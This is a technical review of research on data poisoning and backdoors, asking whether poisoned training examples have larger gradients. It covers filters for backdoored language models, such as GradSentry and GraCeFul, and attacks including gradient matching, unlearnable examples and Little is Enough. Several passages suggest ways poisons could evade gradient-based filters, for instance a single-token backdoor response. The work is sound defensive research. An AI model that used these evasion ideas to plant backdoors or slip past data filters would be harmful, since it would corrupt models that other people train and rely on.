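It also discarded many clean examples from WebQA. The table compares it with GraCeFul, an earlier filter from the same university, using results from Zhao and colleagues' tests. The share of flagged examples that were poisoned can be calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

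| Dataset | Poisoned examples found: GradSentry | Poisoned examples found: GraCeFul | Flagged examples that were poisoned: GradSentry | Flagged examples that were poisoned: GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 89–90% | 54–58% | 100% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | Over 99% | 100% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99–100% | 99% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 98–100% | 95% | 100% |

On WebQA, GradSentry flagged the 340 poisoned examples, but also roughly 250 to 300 of the 3,061 clean ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on WebQA without any poison, it discarded 11% of the examples, compared with less than 1% on the other three datasets. False alarms make up a larger share of the flagged examples when poison is rarer. If 1% of WebQA were poisoned and the false-alarm rate stayed near 10%, only about one flagged example in ten would be poisoned.

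The filter's accuracy depends on which layer it uses. In a test of different parts of the model, it was almost perfect with the output layer and worked about as well with several parts of the last layer. With some weights in the first layer, it found almost none of the poison, and with many weights in the first and middle layers, it flagged nearly everything.

### Entropy and the number of tokens

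Zhao and colleagues explain the high entropy by the two tasks of a poisoned example, which has to preserve normal behaviour and also link the trigger to the malicious phrase. The number of tokens suggests a simpler explanation. Each token contributes one matrix of the simplest kind to the gradient, so a response of T tokens has at most T singular values above zero. If the loss covers only the response, the entropy of a response with fewer than 16 tokens cannot exceed

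log T / log 16

A four-token answer then scores at most 0.5, whatever it contains. The best threshold on FreebaseQA was about 0.755, which no response of eight tokens or fewer can reach. Answers to trivia questions are often that short, and the malicious phrase adds enough tokens to raise the limit. So GradSentry may partly be detecting that the poisoned responses are longer. This would also fit the false alarms on WebQA, if more of its clean answers are long.

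Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter by adding harmless sentences to the prompt and blending the malicious phrase with half or more of the correct answer. The filter still found every poisoned example. But the phrase remained in each response, so this attack does not test whether response length explains the filter's success. Appending an equally long harmless phrase to some clean answers would test this, as would a backdoor that replaces the answer with a single token. Counting the end marker, such a response has two tokens and an entropy of at most 0.25.

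Neither the main experiments nor the appendices compare entropy with plain norms. According to the appendix on evasion, the score is "largely invariant to gradient magnitude", so an attacker gains nothing by making the malicious gradient weaker.

### GraCeFul and clusters of gradients

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes GraCeFul, a method that also uses each example's gradient in the output layer. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient matrix as a sum of slow and fast waves across its rows and columns, and keeps only the slowest 1/64 of these waves. It then reduces the result to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discards the smaller cluster.

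In Wu and colleagues' own tests with three attacks on the same four datasets, filtering cut the attack success rate from 82–99% to zero in every case, even on WebQA, where the filter missed about 40 of the 340 poisoned examples. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer. When the filter used gradients from the first attention layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

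The length of gradients may affect GraCeFul's clusters, even though cosine similarity compares only their directions. GraCeFul reduces each gradient to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the mean first. Suppose all gradients point the same way, with length 1 for clean examples and 3 for poisoned ones. The mean lies between the two groups, so after the subtraction they point in opposite directions. The clusters therefore show that the gradients differ, but not whether they differ in direction or in length.

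Because GraCeFul assumes that the smaller cluster is poisoned, it also discards data when there is no poison. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on clean data, it discarded 48% of WebQA and 22% of CoQA, so gradients can evidently form two clusters without an attacker.

### A gradient that does not train the model

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) combines gradients with attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token when it processes the others. Its method, X-GRAAD, checks the texts that a trained classifier receives rather than its training data. For each token k, it calculates the gradient ∂z/∂eₖ, which measures how strongly the predicted class's score z reacts to small changes in the token's embedding eₖ.

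For each token in a text, X-GRAAD divides the norm of the token's gradient by the text's average norm, then multiplies the result by how far the attention to that token exceeds the text's average. The highest product is the text's anomaly score. If the score is above a threshold set on clean texts, the defence changes a character or two in the most suspicious tokens and classifies the text again. Das and colleagues designed the method for BERT and two similar models, with rare words such as "cf" as triggers.

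This gradient measures the influence of an input on a prediction. Unlike the gradients that update parameters in training, it involves no training label or loss. After a model has learned a backdoor well, the training gradient of a poisoned text is close to zero, but ∂z/∂eₖ is large if the trigger still controls the prediction. Dividing by the text's average means the score compares tokens within one text, not poisoned texts with clean ones.

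### Limiting gradients in text classifiers

An earlier experiment by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, provides indirect evidence about training gradients. They reasoned that poisoned examples should cause large changes in the parameters because the link between a trigger and the attacker's label is highly surprising. They therefore trained classifiers with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. They present the large gradients of poisoned examples as an intuition and report no gradient norms in the main text.

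A classifier gives one label to a whole text, so there is no average over response tokens. Xu and colleagues used film reviews (IMDb), questions (TREC) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia), with three types of model. They poisoned less than 0.5% of the training data. In their simpler attack, they added the phrase "differential privacy" to the start of a text and changed the text's label.

Xu and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately and together. In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, a suitable setting reduced attack success to below 5% and lowered accuracy by less than five points. In one of the best cases, a convolutional network on DBPedia, clipping gradients to a norm of 0.0001 reduced attack success from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.5%. The defence was less selective on TREC. They suggest that this is because TREC's questions are short, so the trigger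 makes up more of each text.

The results for BERT are harder to explain by gradient length alone.

| Dataset | Clipping limit | Attack success, clipping only | Attack success, noise only | Attack success, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 10⁻⁴ | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% |
| DBPedia | 10⁻³ | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| TREC | 10⁻⁶ | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% |

If nearly all gradients exceed the limit, clipping makes poisoned and clean gradients equally long, which should greatly weaken an attack that relies on unusually long gradients. But on DBPedia and TREC, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues do not say in the main text how many gradients exceeded the limit, so many short gradients may not have been clipped, especially late in training.

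The cases where clipping worked don't prove that poisoned gradients are larger either. A very low clipping limit also reduces how far each training step can move the parameters, so the model may learn the trigger more slowly whether or not the poisoned gradients were larger. Recording the gradient norms before clipping would distinguish these explanations.

### Few measurements of plain norms

Recent studies of harmful training text mostly compare gradient directions, and several deliberately remove the gradient's length, or norm. Wang and colleagues score how far an example would move a model towards an unsafe version of itself. They divide each update by its norm because, without this step, the highest-scoring examples had very short responses but did not consistently do the most harm. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its training data and also normalises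 the gradients. The backdoor in the paper's three test models worked more than 99% of the time, so these models would be suitable for measuring norms.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined harmful data without a trigger. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Using models that had already learned this behaviour, they compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, measuring how well each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of the model's harmful answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one aligned better 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Gradient direction can thus be a weak signal too, and its strength varies between models.

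A successful attack on a language model does not by itself imply large gradients. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This can be reconciled with the leverage argument, by which rarer poison needs to deviate further, because that argument concerns a single batch. In a batch of m examples, a poisoned example with gradient g moves the parameters by η · g/m, however many clean examples appear in other batches. If those clean examples do little to undo the movement, the same number of poisoned examples can install the backdoor in a model trained on a much larger dataset without needing larger gradients.

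## Which poisoning attacks succeed without large gradients?

At least three kinds of attack appear to work without unusually large gradients. Clean-label targeted poisons produce gradients that point in about the same direction as another example's gradient. Unlearnable examples make a dataset so easy to fit that a network learns almost nothing useful from it. Attackers can also add the same small push to many gradients, which barely changes their size. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few researchers measured the gradient norm.

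| Attack | What researchers measured | Evidence about gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label targeted poisons | Loss, direction of gradients, distance between gradients | Inferred |
| Unlearnable text | Gradient norm during training | Measured for whole training steps, not single examples |
| Unlearnable images | Loss, accuracy, angle between gradients | Inferred |
| Many small pushes | How often a robust aggregator accepted the poison | Inferred |

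### Imitating the gradient of a target

In gradient matching, the targeted attack from *Witches' Brew*, the attacker slightly alters correctly labeled training pictures so that their gradient resembles the one the target picture would produce if it were added to the training set with the wrong label. The altered pictures belong to the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker can't add the mislabeled target itself, because a person checks the labels.

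The attacker calculates these gradients on a network already trained on clean data. With a for the gradient of the mislabelled target and g₁ to gₚ for the gradients of the poisoned pictures, the attacker searches for alterations that minimise

1 − a · (g₁ + … + gₚ) / (‖a‖ · ‖g₁ + … + gₚ‖)

This is one minus the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of the poisoned gradients. The formula divides by both lengths, so making every poisoned gradient 100 times shorter would not change the result. The search therefore favours neither long nor short gradients.

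Geiping and colleagues match only the gradient's direction because its magnitude varies greatly over training. A poison whose gradient had the right length at one stage would have the wrong length at another. However, they found that matching length as well could make the attack stronger in small, thin networks. Matching length should favour longer poisoned gradients, because a trained network has a large error on the mislabelled target.

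The direction is enough because of how a training step affects the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the mislabelled target. If g is the average gradient of a batch and η a small step size, the attacker's loss changes by about

−η · ‖a‖ · ‖g‖ · cos(a, g)

The loss falls whenever the cosine is positive, and a shorter g only makes it fall more slowly. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the cosine stays above some positive value and the steps are small enough, training converges to a stationary point of the attacker's loss.

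They then tracked the cosine while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on clean and poisoned data. It was positive early in both runs. Later it became negative in the clean run, so ordinary training was working against the attacker, but stayed positive in the poisoned run. The cosine measures the direction of whole-batch gradients, not the length of individual poisoned gradients.

The attack fooled newly trained ResNet-18 networks 90% of the time when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 such attacks on 100 pictures of planes, with eight trials each. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Averaging gradient norms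 over many attacks would therefore mix effective and ineffective poisons.

Geiping and colleagues also found that the internal features of their poisoned pictures were distributed like those of clean ones, so filters based on features did little better than guessing. The earlier formula for the last layer implies that an example with ordinary features and an ordinary error has an ordinary gradient. This suggests that large gradient norms are unlikely for most of these poisons.

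### The few poisons that do the work

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, asked which poisoned pictures an attack needs. They call a poison effective if it belongs to the smallest group that makes the attack succeed on its own. They removed different combinations of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and trained again. When they trained a network from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons, or 40 pictures, were effective. In transfer learning, where the developer keeps a trained network's features and trains only a new last layer, about 90% were effective.

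They attribute the difference to the number of parameters. A poison for a network trained from scratch has to imitate a gradient with millions of entries, and small changes to a picture can rarely do that. In transfer learning, the gradient covers only the last layer, which makes it much easier to imitate. The percentages are approximate because nobody can test every combination of 500 pictures. The comparison also appears to use gradient matching for training from scratch but a different attack for transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope, which imitates the target's features.

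Forty effective poisons in a training set of 50,000 make up 0.08% of the data. With batches of 128, only about one batch in ten contains any of them. The attack therefore relies on small shifts that add up over many steps.

Yang and colleagues then found that, as training went on, the gradients of effective poisons became more similar to the target's gradient but less similar to one another. These gradients became isolated within a few epochs, before the network had learned to misclassify the target. They reason that each poison starts from a different picture, so its gradient takes a different path from its own class towards the target. Ineffective poisons remained in larger clusters.

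A defence called EPIC removes isolated examples from the training data. Within each class, it selects central examples, assigns every example to the nearest one, and discards any central example that has no others assigned to it. On 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, EPIC reduced the average attack success rate from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. The isolated examples must therefore have included most of the poisons that made the attacks succeed.

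Yang and colleagues tried dropping the examples with the highest loss, using several thresholds, but this mostly removed clean examples and left many effective poisons in the data. An example can be isolated without having a high loss. Suppose the pictures labeled "class one" consist of many easy clean ones, many hard ones that the network confuses with class two, and a single poison that the network partly confuses with class three.

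| Example | Prediction | Loss | Error length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean pictures | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hard clean pictures | (0.20, 0.80, 0.00) | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| Poisoned picture | (0.60, 0.00, 0.40) | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The poison's error vector is 0.53 away from those of the easy pictures and 0.98 away from those of the hard ones. The poison is the only example without a close neighbour, yet its error vector is half as long as those of the hard pictures. A rule that discards every example with a loss above 1 would remove all the hard clean pictures and keep the poison.

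Even so, the poison's error is about nine times as long as an easy picture's. If nearly all the clean pictures were easy, the poison would have one of the longer gradients in its class. So the loss rule's failure shows that effective poisons are not the most extreme examples, but not that their gradients are short. Yang and colleagues report distances and cosines, which do not establish whether they are.

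Poisons may behave differently in transfer learning. They can work there by feature collision, like the fish picture with the features of a dog, so their errors could start large and stay large.

These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' plots, in which gradient-matching poisons clearly stand out from clean examples on MNIST, but the two groups looked at different properties at different times. A plot along one direction separates poisons from clean examples only if many poisons share that direction, whereas a poison is isolated if it has few close neighbours. Lee and colleagues plotted the first training step, while Yang and colleagues observed the isolation after several epochs, when the effective poisons had become less similar to one another. Handwritten digits also vary less than photographs, so a small change in gradient may be easier to see on MNIST.

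Alternatively, the points that stand out in the plots may be mostly ineffective poisons. Marking the effective poisons in such a plot and recording the norm of each would settle both questions.

### Making data too easy to learn from

Unlearnable examples are a form of untargeted poisoning that people can use to protect their own data. For instance, the owner of photographs can add invisible noise to them before publishing them. A network trained on the altered photographs appears to learn them well but performs badly on ordinary ones. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise for this purpose.

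An adversarial example is an input altered to increase a network's loss. Error-minimising noise does the reverse. With x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the noise, the method solves

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The method alternates between training a model and adjusting the noise to reduce the model's loss further. The noise comes to contain a simple pattern for each label. A network that learns this pattern can predict the label without using the rest of the picture. Its errors then become small, and so do the gradients it would need to learn what the picture shows.

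Unlearnable examples are an untargeted attack that does not need to conflict with clean data. They resemble a backdoor whose trigger appears in nearly every training image and always agrees with the correct label. Once the network has learned this pattern, poisoned examples should have smaller gradients than clean ones, contrary to the usual claim. Hong and colleagues expected untargeted attacks to produce a high magnitude ratio because they assumed that the poison would conflict with clean data.

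An attacker can construct such patterns without using gradients. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists methods that directly create a shortcut between input and label, for example with a characteristic blur.

### Gradient norms for unlearnable text

Li, Liu and Gao (2023) measured gradient norms directly in *Make Text Unlearnable*. They applied error-minimising changes to film reviews, news articles and question-answering texts, replacing one word in each text. In most classes, the five most common substitutes accounted for around 90% or more of the changes.

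This suggested the simpler method of adding one symbol per label. For example, Li and colleagues put an exclamation mark at the end of positive film reviews and an at sign at the end of negative ones. When they marked only the "World" category of a news dataset, BERT's accuracy on ordinary test articles was 1.5% for that category and 93% for the others.

They traced the gradient norms while fine-tuning BERT on film reviews containing such symbols. After about 250 steps, the norms had fallen so far that the model had almost stopped changing. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, from scratch on the first set of error-minimising changes, and found that its gradients were almost zero throughout training. They suggest that BERT's gradients took longer to shrink because the model first had to overcome what it had learned in pretraining.

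Small errors cannot explain small gradients at the first step of the LSTM run. An untrained classifier with two labels gives each a probability of about 0.5, so every example has an error length of about 0.71. Li and colleagues report that the changes reduced an untrained LSTM's loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6833, which raises the probability of the correct label from 0.500 to 0.505. The values at the start of the run may be near zero because the gradients of positive and negative reviews partly cancelled, or because the LSTM learned the pattern within a few steps.

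The measurements also cover whole training steps, and all the training texts contained the changes, so they don't compare clean and poisoned examples in the same batch. They do show that a successful untargeted attack can produce very small gradients.

In one of Li and colleagues' LSTMs, which had already learned the symbols, the loss was 0.446 on original reviews and 0.078 on altered ones. As a rough comparison, single reviews with exactly these losses would have error lengths of 0.51 and 0.11. If their features were equally long, the original review's last-layer gradient would be nearly five times as long as the altered one's.

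### Loss and accuracy for unlearnable images

The evidence for images comes mainly from loss and accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained ResNet-18 on 25 altered versions of CIFAR-10. The training loss fell below 0.5 within ten epochs for nearly 85% of them. When the average loss is 0.5, the average error length is at most 0.56, while any misclassified example has an error length of at least 0.71.

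The faster the loss fell, the lower the network's peak accuracy on clean test images during training. The peak matters because a developer can stop training when accuracy is highest. With error-minimising noise that was the same for every image in a class, the peak was 33%. With a form of error-maximising noise, the final accuracy was only 8%, but it had peaked at 57%. So among these attacks, those that made the loss fall faster, and presumably the gradients shrink faster, were more reliable.

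A network can learn something from unlearnable examples before the noise dominates training. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), training a small linear classifier on such examples first moved its parameters towards the best solution for clean data and then away from it. Gradients may therefore have an ordinary size early in training, even when they are very small later.

Gradient length depends on the network used to measure it. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassified 96% of the pictures with the strongest error-maximising noise, so nearly all of them would have large errors in that network. A network trained on the same pictures learns to classify them by their noise, and the errors shrink. A developer who checked the gradients with an existing clean model would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who checked them late in training on the noisy pictures.

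Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, measured how easy the altered pictures are to fit. When each class had its own random noise pattern, a linear model correctly classified 49,963 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On the unaltered pictures, a linear model reached only 46.5% accuracy. Deep networks trained on five kinds of unlearnable data correctly classified at least 99.98% of new pictures that contained the noise, but only 10% to 15% of clean ones.

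In these trained networks, at least 85% of the clean pictures therefore had an error length of 0.71 or more, while the predictions for nearly all the poisoned ones were correct. This strongly suggests that the clean pictures had larger gradients. However, the networks were trained without any clean pictures. Including some would have made their errors smaller, because the networks would have learned from them too.

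### Why unlearnable data does not stand out

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, by Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), compares the direction of the average gradient for batches of clean pictures with its direction for the same pictures with noise, using eight kinds of unlearnable data. The cosine between the two gradients ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 before training. By epoch 10, it was between −0.10 and 0.01 for all eight kinds, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Calculating a cosine requires both gradients' lengths, so the same experiment could also show which gradients are longer.

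If the poison and clean gradients are exactly perpendicular, the poison's term in the earlier formula for the fall in clean loss is zero. A small step then reduces the clean loss as much as a smaller step on the clean pictures alone would. Unlearnable examples therefore waste training steps but do not undo what the network learns from clean data.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that the attack needs to alter nearly all of the data. With half of CIFAR-10 altered, test accuracy was still 89% to 91% for the eight methods. With 90% altered, it was 70% to 82%. It fell to between 9% and 30% only when every picture contained the noise.

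A defence that looks for rare, large gradients is therefore of little use here. If all the data is poisoned, there is no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from. If 10% of the data is clean, the clean examples are likely to have the larger gradients once the network has learned the noise. Discarding examples with large gradients would then remove the ones that keep the network accurate.

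If low loss protects the data, raising the loss should make the data useful again. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tested this with adversarial training, in which the developer alters each picture to increase its loss before training the network on it. As the permitted alterations grew, the loss on unlearnable data rose until it matched the loss on clean data, and the network learned from the pictures again. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy on data with error-minimising noise from 25% to 80%, almost the same as on clean data. However, the alterations may also have hidden the noise pattern, so these results don't prove that small gradients alone prevent learning.

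Goldblum and colleagues write that TensorClog, an attack from 2019, alters training pictures to make the network's gradients nearly vanish, while keeping the pictures similar to the originals. Unlike unlearnable examples, these pictures leave the network with a high training loss. According to another survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the attack increased training loss by 300% and test error by 272% on CIFAR-10.

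TensorClog's examples therefore have high loss but small gradients, because the error signal fades before it can change the parameters much. The same happened with some clean text in the network with tanh activation functions. A defender who looked for either low loss or large gradients would miss these examples. The attack's stated objective is to minimise the gradient norm, but the reported changes in loss and error don't show how small the norms became.

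### Many small pushes in one direction

A poisoned gradient can have ordinary length and still shift the average, as long as many others shift it the same way. Suppose gradients have a million entries, each varying independently with a variance of 1. A clean gradient then has a length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000. If an attacker adds a push of length 20 in a fixed direction, the typical length becomes

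√(1,000,000 + 20²) ≈ 1,000.2

If the entries follow a normal distribution, the lengths of clean gradients vary by about 0.7, so the extra 0.2 is too small to identify a poisoned gradient by its length.

If 5% of the gradients carry the push, the average moves by 0.05 × 20 = 1 in that direction. The variance along the same direction rises from 1 to

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 20

A defender who knew the direction could easily separate the poisoned gradients from the clean ones, because the poisoned ones would lie around 20 along it and the clean ones around 0.

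However, the defender usually has to find the direction first. The shared push adds 400 to the dot product of any two poisoned gradients, but the dot product of two unrelated gradients varies by about 1,000. In a batch of 100 with five poisoned gradients, this random variation would hide the pattern. A standard result about random matrices implies that the principal direction starts to reveal a push of this size only with about 2,800 gradients. Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, so the number would differ in practice.

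Attackers in federated training can choose pushes like this because they send their updates directly. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes Little is Enough, a 2019 attack by Baruch and colleagues in which malicious participants send the estimated average of the clean gradients plus a shift proportional to each parameter's normal variation.

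Such an update can be closer to the clean average than most honest updates are. In the example with a million entries, shifting every entry by 0.3 standard deviations puts the malicious update 300 from the average, while a typical clean gradient is 1,000 away. But the malicious update is an extreme outlier along the direction of the shift, where it is still 300 from the average and a typical clean gradient is only about 1 away.

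### From small pushes to poisoned pictures

Such a push is harder to produce with poisoned pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so there may be no picture that produces the gradient the attacker wants. To see how close poisoned pictures can come, Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient inversion, a technique developed to reconstruct private training data from gradients. They started from a malicious gradient and searched for pictures and labels whose gradients resembled it.

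The experiments used three malicious gradients: one that reverses the average gradient, one that makes the average perpendicular to the clean one, and the small shift from Little is Enough. The target was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain mini-batch gradient descent. When 1% of each batch was poisoned, images based on the first two gradients slowed training slightly at most, while images based on Little is Enough made three of four training runs collapse.

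These collapses are not clear evidence that small gradients are enough, because the poisoned gradients may have been large. Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted the size of the shift to do the most damage to whichever average the developer used, and an ordinary average does not limit the shift.

Their tests with Multi-Krum are more informative. This robust aggregator measures how far each gradient lies from its closest neighbours and averages only the gradients with the smallest distances. Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate up to 10% poison, so it kept about 90% of the gradients. The table shows how many poisoned gradients it accepted.

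| Aim of the malicious gradient | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the average | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Make the average perpendicular | 0% | 0.03% | 18% |
| Small shift (Little is Enough) | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Multi-Krum accepted the small-shift poisons about as often as it would an average gradient, so their gradients must have been close to the clean ones and probably didn't have unusually large norms. With 5% poison, these attacks greatly reduced the network's accuracy. But Multi-Krum still made the network more robust overall, and a high acceptance rate did not always mean a successful attack.

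The effective poisons that Yang and colleagues found had few close neighbours, but the small-shift poisons passed a test based on closeness to other gradients. Having few close neighbours is therefore not a general sign of poison either.

The attack was weaker when the developer trained the network with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. The poison slowed training but did not make the network useless. At 20% poison, one version delayed the best accuracy from epoch 4 to epoch 34 and reduced it from 67% to 61%. The attack was also weaker when the poisoned pictures had to stay close to real ones.

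Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting impractical for now, because the attacker sees the network's current parameters and adds new poisoned pictures at every step. Most attackers can poison a dataset only once, before training begins. They would have to find pictures that keep pushing in the same direction even as the network changes, which these experiments did not test.

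## Which clean examples also have large gradients?

Any clean example that the network predicts badly can have a large gradient, because gradient length depends heavily on prediction error. Such examples include accidentally mislabelled examples, ambiguous cases, and members of rare classes or groups. If poisoned examples are rare, most examples with large gradients may be clean.

An honest labelling mistake produces the same gradient as an attacker's identical label change, so the gradient's length cannot reveal who chose the label.

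The error may never shrink for ambiguous examples. Suppose a blurry digit could be a 4 or a 9, and annotators choose each label half the time. The best prediction gives each label a probability of 0.5, which leaves an error length of 0.71 whichever label the picture has. The network could reduce this error further only by memorising individual pictures.

Rare classes have large errors mainly because the network learns them late. Suppose 500 of 54,649 training pictures show the digit 8, and the other nine digits share the rest equally. A network that has learned only these frequencies has an error length of 1.04 on an 8 and 0.94 on any other digit, so the gap is small at first. But a batch of 256 contains about 28 pictures of each common digit and only two or three 8s, so the network fits the common digits sooner. Their errors shrink while those on the 8s stay large. The same can happen to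 a rare subgroup that looks different from the rest of its class.

### Hard and mislabelled images

In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul and colleagues ranked training images by two scores, each averaged over ten separately trained networks. GraNd is an example's expected gradient norm at a given point in training, and EL2N is the expected length of its error vector. After a few epochs, EL2N closely approximated GraNd and was slightly better for choosing training data.

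The CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest EL2N scores were typical views of their class. Those with the highest scores were blurry, showed objects from odd angles or against unexpected backgrounds, or had doubtful labels. When Paul and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels, the relabeled pictures tended to score higher than before, and higher than pictures with true labels. A high score can indicate a false label, but many hard pictures with correct labels also score highly.

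The effect of removing high scorers depended on how much data remained:

- Removing the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy, so the half with larger errors contained nearly everything the network needed.
- When Paul and colleagues kept only 40% of the pictures, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest scorers, or 1% of the dataset. With 10% random labels, the best selection left out more.
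- When they kept 50%, leaving out the highest scorers no longer improved accuracy on the data with the original labels.

The most useful pictures were therefore those with scores just below the very highest. Paul and colleagues advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples without separate data to check accuracy, because an example may be the only one of its kind.

They also found that gradient norms from a single run, early in training, did not rank examples well. A defence that filters gradients during training uses gradients from only one run, so chance may partly determine which clean examples it flags. Kirsch reproduced the EL2N result at epoch 20 and found that GraNd scores from later in training were useful too.

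### Low-quality and repetitive text

Language models also produce large gradients on clean but low-quality data. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used four automatic measures of quality to score WizardLM, a dataset of instructions and responses. For each measure, they compared the 200 highest-scoring and 200 lowest-scoring examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, gradients for the low-scoring examples were 1.4 to 4.7 times as large, depending on the quality measure and the part of the attention layers.

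These figures are nuclear norms, which add up a gradient's singular values, not Euclidean norms. The gradients of the low-scoring data were also concentrated in fewer directions, so the Euclidean gap was probably wider. On Magpie, which was already fairly clean, the gap in nuclear norm nearly disappeared. Poisoned text might therefore stand out more in a carefully cleaned dataset than in a messy one.

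Response length may explain part of the gap, because averaging the loss over tokens tends to give longer responses smaller gradients. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) also found that longer responses had smaller gradients throughout the fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B.

*Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GrADS, a selection method that avoids examples with very large or very small gradients. It fine-tunes a model for one epoch, records a gradient score for each example and keeps the examples whose scores are most common. The paper describes rare examples with large gradients as often "noisy, confusing, or overly difficult".

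Trained on half of a medical dataset chosen by GrADS, Qwen1.5-7B scored 5.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 3.8 on all the data and 3.5 on a random half. GrADS also discards examples with unusually small gradients, so these scores don't prove that the examples with large gradients were harmful. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) objects that an example with a moderate gradient can still do great damage if the gradient points against the model's general knowledge.

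Large gradients also occur in ordinary pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, found that batches with spikes in gradient norm often contained long repeated sequences. Removing documents with 32 or more repetitions of a short sequence eliminated many of the spikes. However, text that coincided with a spike in a larger model did not always do so in a smaller one, or when the data came in a different order.

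### What clipping does to rare groups

DP-SGD, which clips large gradients and adds noise for privacy, can reduce accuracy on rare groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reduced the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone and 77% with both. Accuracy on 2s, a common digit, fell only from 99% to 98% with both. Most of the loss on 8s therefore required both clipping and noise, and a defence against poisoning could clip without adding noise.

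At the start of ordinary training, the average gradient had a norm of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for common digits. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov averaged the gradients of each class within a batch, and averaging over fewer examples tends to leave a longer gradient. If all the individual gradients were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the smaller number of 8s would alone make their average about 3.5 times as long as that of a common digit. The difference between single examples may therefore be much smaller than the reported norms suggest.

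A group can lose accuracy without being small. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the experiment with rare 8s and then predicted income from two census datasets.

| Data | Group | Training and test examples | Accuracy lost with DP-SGD (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit 8 | 500 (training only) | 68 |
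| MNIST | Digit 2 | 5,958 (training only) | 7 |
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 7.4 |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 2.8 |
| Dutch | Men | 30,273 | 15.3 |
| Dutch | Women | 30,147 | 4.7 |

Men lost more accuracy in both sets of census data, although they were never the smaller group. Their average gradient norm was also higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that large gradients are the direct cause of the unequal losses, and that a small group size is only one possible reason for them.

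In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue that clipping's effect on the direction of the batch's average gradient matters more than its effect on the length. Clipping shortens only long gradients, so it turns the average away from groups that have them. They tested this without added noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. Accuracy on 8s was 93.5% when they reproduced only clipping's effect on the average's length, and 84.1% when they reproduced only its effect on direction.

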